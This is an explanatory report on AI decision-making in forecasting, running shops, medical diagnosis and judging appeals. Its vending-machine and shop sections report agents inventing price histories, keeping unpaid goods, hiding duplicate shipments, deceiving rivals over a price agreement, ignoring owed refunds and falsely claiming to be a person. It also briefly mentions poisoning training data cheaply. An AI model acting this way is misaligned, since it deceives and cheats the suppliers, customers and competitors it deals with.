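Suppose a port faces a 30% chance of a dockers' strike that would cost it £100 million, and it could offer a pay rise costing £20 million. Even an accurate forecast of 30% isn't enough for the port to decide whether to offer the rise, because the figure averages over both choices. If the port is equally likely to offer the rise or not, the chance of a strike could be 45% without it and 15% with it. The rise would then save £30 million on average and be worth paying for. But the chances could also be 35% and 25%, which have the same average, and the rise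 would then save only £10 million on average, less than it costs.

The port needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if it takes a particular action. Prediction markets seldom offer them, partly because the markets have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met. AI companies already sell conditional forecasts, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there told Alexander in November that they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were preparing a better test.

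### When a conditional forecast misleads

An accurate conditional forecast can still lead to bad decisions. In a hypothetical example, half of all ports have angry workforces, and managers offer a pay rise at 80% of those ports but at only 20% of the calm ones.

| Ports | Chance of a strike after an offer | Chance of a strike without one |
|---|---|---|
| Angry workforce | 50% | 70% |
| Calm workforce | 2% | 7% |
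| All ports together | 40% | 20% |

Offering a pay rise makes a strike less likely at both kinds of port. Yet across all ports, strikes are twice as common after an offer, because managers mostly make offers when trouble is likely. A forecaster who knew only that a port had made an offer would be right to predict a 40% chance of a strike, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that offers cause strikes. In Alexander's political example, if voters throw out a government because the economy is already weak, the economy may do badly under the next government whatever that government does.

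The manager needs a causal forecast, which compares the same port with and without the offer. One approach is to ask for a separate conditional forecast for every combination of relevant facts, such as an angry workforce and no offer. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but feasible for AI. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The approach fails if the important fact, such as the workers' anger, isn't on the list.

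Causal forecasts are hard to score because each port either makes the offer or doesn't, so researchers never see the result of the other choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load the same saved game many times, change one decision and count the outcomes. If a city falls in 40 of 100 games without a wall and in 15 of 100 with one, the wall cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, and they can compare an AI's forecast with that figure. A game is much simpler than the world, but it may show how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

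*No Note Is an Island* (2026) instead scores forecasts of how five real policy changes affected activity around crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese social network Weibo. A statistical model estimates from earlier data what would have happened without each change. If actual activity was within 20% of that estimate, the correct answer is "stable". Twelve people and several language models answered the same 40 questions. This method could work for many real policies, but the answer key is an estimate, and 40 questions about five events provide much less evidence than 40 separate events would.

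Even ordinary forecasts become hard to score once people act on them. If a port's managers hear that a strike is 80% likely and avert it by raising pay, the forecast gets a poor Brier score even though it was useful. In a discussion at Harvard Kennedy School, the security expert Juliette Kayyem said that officials should judge success by the harm avoided. She wants AI to inform decisions up to the point of action, with a person responsible for what follows.

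### Distant events and fast-changing fields

The tournaments in which AI has done well last a few months, while many important decisions depend on what happens over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better for these longer periods, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this. There is also little evidence on how well people forecast that far ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

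Slow feedback also makes long-range forecasting hard to train. Developers can give an AI old data, ask it about past events, and repeat this as often as they like, which no person could do. But a model that has read about those events in training may already know the answers. A clean test of 20-year forecasts would need a capable model that knew nothing about the last 20 years.

AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The institute's researchers told Alexander that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption would imply.

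### Choosing the question

In all of these tests, someone else chose the questions. If the dockers are really angry about night shifts, someone who asks only how they would respond to a pay rise will miss the cause, even if the forecast is perfect. Good Judgment collects topics from people who have decisions to make, and complains that ForecastBench's questions often don't resemble theirs. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says the most advanced systems can now write their own questions. Alexander expects better forecasters to be better at noticing dangers that nobody has asked about, such as a new pandemic, but no tournament has tested that.

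One could score a question by how much its answer would improve a decision. Suppose the port thinks the pay rise is equally likely to save £30 million or £10 million. The average saving is £20 million, exactly what the rise costs, so on average the port would do equally well with or without it. If the port knew which figure was right, it would pay for the rise only if the saving were £30 million, and would be £5 million better off on average. Asking how much the rise would reduce the risk is therefore worth up to £5 million to the port. To estimate a question's value, an AI would need to know the port's options and priorities, and the same question would have a different value for the dockers' union.

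## Running a business and choosing ventures

Unlike a forecaster, whose work ends with a probability, a shopkeeper has to buy stock based on her forecast and bear any loss. If she orders too many candles in March, she has less money for cold drinks in June.

A small shop is a good test of whether AI can handle many linked decisions whose effects show up later. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has built simulated shops and opened real ones. A study led from the University of Michigan instead tested a single judgement about which new products would attract the most money.

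### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an AI agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It can search the web for products, email wholesalers, check its stock and bank balance, and write notes. A second AI stands in for a worker who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices the agent chooses. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

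Each decision is easy alone but depends on the others. Suppose the agent sells ten cans of a drink a day at $2 each, and raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 20%. If the agent paid $1 a can, the higher price lowers its daily profit from $10 to $9.60. If it paid $1.50, the higher price raises its profit from $5 to $5.60. So the right price depends on how well the agent bargained with its supplier a week earlier.

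| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Each model had five runs and the person had only one, so the table can't show how much people's results vary. In its best run, Claude worked out that drinks sell faster at weekends, which the person missed, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

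Most of the collapses began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. The worker reported that the items were missing. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Claude declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second's notice of legal action.

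These failures came mainly from poor planning. The agents acted on a mistaken assumption without checking it, then based further plans on it. Running out of memory doesn't explain the failures well. The agents could see only the most recent part of their history, but Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

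### Higher scores and worse manners

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder because some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. Each run lasts a simulated year unless the business goes bankrupt, and only money in the bank counts toward the score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the latest results, from September.

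| Model | Developer | Average bank balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best models no longer start failing partway through the year. They keep using their tools at a steady rate and are good at finding low prices. All the models have the same tools, so differences in their results come from the models themselves or from luck. Luck could matter because each model had only five or six runs.

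Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best result so far. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would reach $63,000 in the middle of 2031. This projection is weak because it extends a straight line through only a few record scores, and one new strategy could bring the date forward by years.

Some of the profit comes from conduct that would get a real shopkeeper into trouble. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In another Andon Labs version, where several models compete on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with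 competitors and, when running a machine alone, ignored customers who were owed refunds, according to Inc. Russia.

The models might treat real customers better, because they knew they were in a simulation and their instructions said that only the bank balance mattered. But the scoring rule rewards an agent for keeping a refund it owes, and a company that judged an AI manager on profit alone would make the same mistake. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of AI-run vending machines, also argues that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

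### Claude runs a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with real money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system, while Andon's staff stocked the shop.

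The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk. But when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others made similar requests, it bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

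It also handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave some goods away. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was 1 April and inventing a meeting in which security said it was all an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion.

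Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports the second phase, in which the company used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

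Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

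| Failure | Likely main cause | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Panicking over a late delivery (Vending-Bench) | Poor planning | The best newer models work steadily all year |
| Selling cubes below cost | Poor planning and eagerness to please | Visible costs and compulsory price checks mostly cured it |
| Ignoring the $100 offer | Poor planning | Newer models with better tools priced and sourced goods reliably |
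| Inventing a payment account | Memory | Claudius gained a tool for creating payment links |
| Bringing back discounts | Eagerness to please, then memory | Discounts fell, but refunds and store credit rose |
| Claiming to be a person | Unknown | Anthropic describes no repeat |
| Giving away stock | Eagerness to please | Free items halved in the office, but the newsroom machine still failed |

Anthropic blames the discounts on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which led it to act like a friend who wants to be nice. Better tools do little to fix this, because an agent can know exactly what a cube cost and still give it away. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and its employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change helped.

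### A shop with rent and staff

Andon Labs then tried a larger business. In April 2026 it opened a gift shop in San Francisco, with two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired the employees and chose the stock. But SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

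Luna predicted a profit within three months, though Andon's founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. Bloomberg reported that the shop had lost about $13,000 before the end of April, partly because it stocked too many kinds of scented candle. A journalist who visited in September found no customers, and the shop was still losing money.

These are failures of planning, and a newer model with better tools did not prevent them. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, has said that Luna can do each task separately but may lack something more strategic. But it is hard to know how much of the loss to blame on Luna, because the rent alone is about $250 a day and nobody has given a human manager the same shop and budget. A café that Andon opened in Stockholm under another agent had a better start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). However, it had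 been open for only two weeks, and curiosity alone may bring people in that early.

### Thirty ventures and one judgement

The Michigan study removed nearly all of these difficulties. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models and people which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, where the public helps pay for new products before they are made. The projects were still collecting money, so nobody could look up the answers. The models and the people read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

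Each model compared every project with each of the other 29, in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The more comparisons a project won, the higher it ranked. A group of 346 managers shared out the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers then measured how well each ranking matched the money raised:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₃₀²) / (30 × (30² − 1))

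Here d is the gap between a project's predicted place and its actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average d², which follows from this formula.

| Who ranked the projects | Correlation (ρ) | Typical error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% |
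| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% |

Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so its score is probably a little inflated, although several others scored above 0.60.

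The correlation weights all ranking mistakes equally, but an investor mostly needs to find the few big winners. Two of the 30 projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of the money. The pooled managers had both in their top five, so their choices raised 85% as much as the best possible five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices.

The study's list of projects also suggests that much of the task was easier than it sounds. It classes 17 of the 30 as apps, software or websites, and these raised a median of $282. The other 13, nearly all physical products, raised a median of $21,821. Ranking the second group above the first, without ordering the projects within each group, gives a correlation of 0.63, which is higher than every person in the study achieved and fairly close to Gemini's result. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results,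 so it would need testing on new projects. But it fits Kahneman and Klein's report that simple formulas often beat experts by applying a useful cue every time.

### Why adding a person lowered the score

When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They found no pairing of a person and a model that did better than its stronger member. Averaging can help forecasters when their errors differ, so this result needs explaining. For two rankings with equal weight, the combined correlation is roughly

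(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2c)

where c is the correlation between the two rankings. The closest agreement the study found between an investor and a leading model was about 0.58, and putting that into the formula gives 0.67, the same as the actual result. If an equally good investor had agreed with Gemini much less, with c at 0.2, the combined ranking would have scored 0.77 and beaten Gemini alone. A second opinion is useful when it contains something the first one missed, and this investor seems to have noticed mostly what Gemini had already noticed, with more errors.

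The researchers only merged finished rankings, so the finding doesn't show that human involvement is unhelpful in general. People who discuss a project with an AI before deciding might do better. An investor can also usually meet the founders and try the product, which would give her information the model doesn't have.

The test also measured only money raised within a few weeks, which doesn't show whether a company delivered its product or ever made a profit. The researchers repeated the test with the models alone on 26 more projects. Scores were somewhat lower, partly because more of the projects had raised almost nothing and were hard to tell apart.

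### Choosing once and managing for months

These tests suggest why managing is harder for AI than choosing, but they don't establish that people are better at managing and AI is better at choosing. The venture study compared AI with 349 people, but Vending-Bench had one human player and the real shops had none. The tests also used different models.

When an AI runs a shop, one mistake affects its later decisions, whereas an error in one of Gemini's 870 comparisons would not affect the others. One agent mistakenly treated its business as closed and stopped selling altogether. Newer models have improved most on this problem, at least in simulation.

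Running a business also differs from judging project summaries because customers can argue with the model, and they soon learn which arguments work. A model could therefore be excellent at picking products and still be persuaded to sell them at a loss. Firm rules, such as a minimum price the agent can't change, would limit the losses even without a better model.

The third difference is that the researchers told Gemini exactly what to decide. Nobody told Luna that opening day needed staff, or asked Claudius whether $100 was a good price for six cans of drink. A manager has to notice when a decision is needed, which the venture study did not test.

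Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has AI agents both think of businesses and run them for real profit. One business sells funeral programmes printed the same day, and has made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177. With so few sales, it is too early to tell whether the agents chose bad ideas or ran reasonable ones badly.

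## Diagnosing patients and deciding court cases

Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, because a scan or an operation can show, for example, whether the patient had appendicitis. Judges may never find out whether they decided a case correctly, since two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree about who should win. Researchers can therefore check AI's diagnoses against confirmed ones, but they can mostly only compare its legal decisions with those people make.

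Judges and doctors both face questions of fact and questions of value. A judge may have to work out who threw the first punch. A doctor who has correctly found a slow-growing cancer in a 90-year-old still has to help him decide whether an operation is worth the pain. But nearly all the medical research is about the questions of fact.

### Hard cases on paper

AI has done best on written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's system MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or AI being evaluated starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to name the disease. A language model with the full case file gives each result only when asked, and invents a plausible one if the file has none. Another model compares the diagnosis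 with the published one. The evaluation also adds up the cost of the medical tests.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and the others choose tests that distinguish between them, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to unnecessary expense and check for errors. In one case, a hospital patient withdrawing from alcohol had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted swallowing it, and the whole diagnosis cost $795.

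| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and Microsoft barred them from using search engines or reference works because the answers were online. In October 2026 the journal Science published a new version of the study, in which doctors could use textbooks and the internet. They got 36% right and MAI-DxO got 83%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The ban therefore explains some, but not most, of the original gap. On 325 simulated cases built from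 emergency patients' records, MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%.

The recorded diagnoses used to score AI can also be wrong. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases, they corrected the diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. If those cases were typical, a perfect doctor would score only about 82% against the uncorrected records. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* gives a similar warning about its system, MIRA, which matched the hospital's diagnosis in 89% of 574 cases, including 99% of the appendicitis cases but only 72% of the pneumonia cases. Pneumonia is often harder to confirm than appendicitis, which a surgeon can see, so the hospital's diagnosis may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as MIRA's mistakes.

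### What written cases leave out

Every patient in the journal's cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose healthy people with a disease. Suppose a system detects a rare disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 10 patients in 10,000 have the disease, the system finds nine of them and wrongly flags about 500 others. Each false alarm may lead to more tests, some of them painful or risky.

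AI may also order too many tests for sick people. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those doctors chose. Similarly, o3 alone had costs 2.6 times as high as the doctors in Microsoft's study. MAI-DxO's lower costs suggest that developers can largely fix this problem by making the system consider costs.

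Written cases also leave out much of the work of gathering facts. In a Harvard study of 76 emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 read the same notes as the doctors. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that o1 was right 67% of the time on the first brief notes, and the doctors 50% to 55%. With fuller information, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, which narrowed its lead to as little as about two patients. o1 could not see how the patients looked or behaved, and staff had already taken each patient's pulse and written the nurse's note.

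Google DeepMind tested its "AI co-clinician" in 120 simulated video consultations, with doctors playing the patients. The system could correct a patient's inhaler technique and guide another through a shoulder examination. But experienced doctors were better at noticing warning signs and carrying out examinations, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

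### Why a doctor with AI can do worse than AI alone

Hospitals are more likely to give doctors AI than to replace them with it, so several trials compare doctors working with and without AI. In a randomised simulation reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 23.

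Other trials have found less benefit, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the early results as divergent. Ethan Goh of Stanford University led a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. Those who used GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who didn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't use it.

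A doctor may not benefit from a better adviser, because she has to know when to change her mind. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the doctor and the AI are both right in 55, only the AI is right in 25, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 15. Alone, the doctor gets 60 right and the AI gets 80. The table shows how they do together.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Cases right |
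|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 60 |
| Accepts the AI's answer one time in five, at random | 64 |
| Accepts it half the time, at random | 70 |
| Always accepts it | 80 |
| Accepts it in 22 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 4 of the 5 where only she is right | 81 |

To beat the AI, the doctor must recognise most of its good corrections and most of its mistakes. Even if she never gave up a right answer, she would have to accept more than 20 of the 25 corrections. That is difficult, because she has misunderstood the cases where she needs correcting.

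This explanation assumes that the doctor and the AI have the same information, as they do in a written case. A doctor who has examined the patient may have good reasons to reject the AI's advice, and her own answer would then be right more often than in this example.

### Forty thousand visits in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI on ordinary patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for advice, or a red warning that the officer must read before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

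*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had it, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. At first they often ignored the red warnings, and Penda had to coach them and show them how they compared with their colleagues.

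In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without AI and 48% with it. Since only about 4% of patients in each group reported feeling unwell, most of these errors can't have affected how people felt a week later.

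OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for caution. The panel also judged care from written notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

The best evidence from 2026 is a second study at Penda, which measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a harmful missed diagnosis, and death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

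Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so chance could explain this result too.

The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI patients and 401 of the others, while another supplied 90 AI patients and 585 others. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison is misleading.

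The trial was big enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a small improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a small improvement would take about 139,000 people. The standard formula, adjusted for patients who share a clinician, implies that a trial of about that size could detect a fall from 2% to 1.75%. The actual trial's result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. A small benefit could be worthwhile, because the tool costs four cents per patient.

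As in the first study, the recorded care was better with AI. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the officers did not prescribe antibiotics correctly any more often.

The officers also made limited use of the advice. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the reviewers thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. They probably missed some of the tool's potential benefit, as in the imaginary 100 cases. But following every warning would not be safe either, since the reviewers rated 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

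In one visit, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, which she had overlooked, and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Finding it took both the AI's alert and her examination. A 14-day trial would miss most of the benefit of finding such a defect, which may come years later.

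Trials like this are rare. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) counts 84 randomised trials among roughly 12,000 studies published between 2023 and mid-2026. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also describes a trade-off in what researchers measure. They can easily link an improved diagnosis to the AI, but deaths matter more and are harder to link to it because they have many other causes.

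AI is therefore very good at naming a disease once someone has collected the facts. It also helps clinicians avoid errors in ordinary visits. Nobody has yet shown that this makes patients healthier, and the evidence barely covers managing an illness such as diabetes over many years. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may help more. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients in a Boston emergency department, according to NDTV's *Microsoft AI Beats Doctors In Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*.

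### An appeal with no answer key

The best-known experiment on AI as a judge is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), from the University of Chicago Law School. It compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges by giving it a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that the judges had decided in an earlier study.

The appeal had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (earlier rulings on similar questions) or went against it. Comparing the versions shows how much precedent and sympathy each affect a judge's decision. Here are two imaginary judges deciding whether to uphold a conviction.

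| Version of the case | Chance that Judge Adams upholds | Chance that Judge Brown upholds |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 90% | 80% |
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 90% | 40% |
| Precedent opposes conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 10% | 80% |
| Precedent opposes conviction, sympathetic defendant | 10% | 40% |

For Adams, precedent changes the chance by 80 percentage points and sympathy has no effect. For Brown, precedent has no effect and sympathy changes the chance by 40 percentage points.

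Like Adams, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. Law students in the same experiment had also decided like Adams, but the professional judges were closer to Brown. Posner and Saran rewrote their instructions in several ways, but none made GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They call it a "formalist" judge, meaning one who applies the legal rules regardless of who benefits.

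The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single case. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the size of the effect on judges is uncertain. Posner and Saran also tested only one model, and newer models may respond to instructions differently.

### Consistency or discretion

The judges' sympathy could be a human weakness or a kind of wisdom, according to a Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

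On the first reading, GPT-4o did the job properly and the judges did not. Two people who did the same thing should get the same verdict, even if one has a more touching life story or a lawyer who tells it better. Precedent also lets people know in advance what the law allows. Judges who set it aside whenever they feel sorry for someone are making law they were not elected to make.

On the second view, the judges were using discretion that the law needs. Legislators and earlier courts could not foresee every case, so applying their rules strictly will sometimes produce a result none of them would have wanted. Sympathy can alert a judge to such a case. Precedents also improve partly because judges sometimes refuse to follow them, and a court of formalists would repeat an old injustice until a legislature corrected it.

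The experiment can't settle this, because it measured what influenced the judges, not whether it should have. But it poses a problem for defenders of discretion, because discretion is easiest to defend when a judge can explain why a case is an exception, and sympathy for a defendant isn't a sufficient explanation. Many legal systems let judges consider a defendant's character when choosing a sentence, but not when deciding what the law forbids. A better test would vary a fact that arguably ought to matter, such as whether the defendant had acted under threat, and check whether the AI took it into account.

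Posner has since had ChatGPT mark exams from his contracts course. Its marks closely matched his own, although he had given it little guidance. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that he then joined professors from different law schools for a larger study. AI can evidently reproduce a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. But professors reward careful legal argument, so the result fits the earlier one, in which GPT-4o decided like a law student.

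Posner does not expect AI to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post he and Saran published about their paper, concludes that AI should support judges instead of imitating them. According to a note at the top, Claude wrote the post.

### Whether AI would be neutral

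Some judges and scholars hope that AI could make the law more objective, for example by reporting what the words of a statute ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise. An article on Lawfare objects similarly to the idea that a machine could interpret the Constitution without bias. If a constitution bans "cruel" punishments, someone has to decide whether that means what people considered cruel when it was written or what people consider cruel today. An AI can argue for either answer, but choosing between them is a political and moral decision. That choice is harder to see when the developer or the person writing the prompt makes it.

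Speakers on a panel at Harvard Law School agreed that judges should not hand over decisions to an AI model. One argued that a model's answers depend on random and arbitrary choices in its design, so they do not show how an ordinary reader would understand a text. She also cited research by Google staff which found that someone could plant false facts in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web addresses. People with a case before an AI judge would have a strong motive to do this.

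An AI that follows precedent can still be unreliable. Posner and Saran tested whether GPT-4o ignored one distraction, but they didn't test whether it would give the same answer if a lawyer reworded the argument. An AI's mistakes would also spread further than a human judge's. A judge with an odd view of contract law affects the cases in her own court, and other judges can overrule her. If every court used the same model, its mistakes would recur in all of them, including on appeal.

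The experiment also covered only a small part of a judge's work, since GPT-4o received settled facts and written arguments. A trial judge has to decide which witness to believe, what evidence to allow and how long a sentence should be, and none of these studies tested AI on those decisions.

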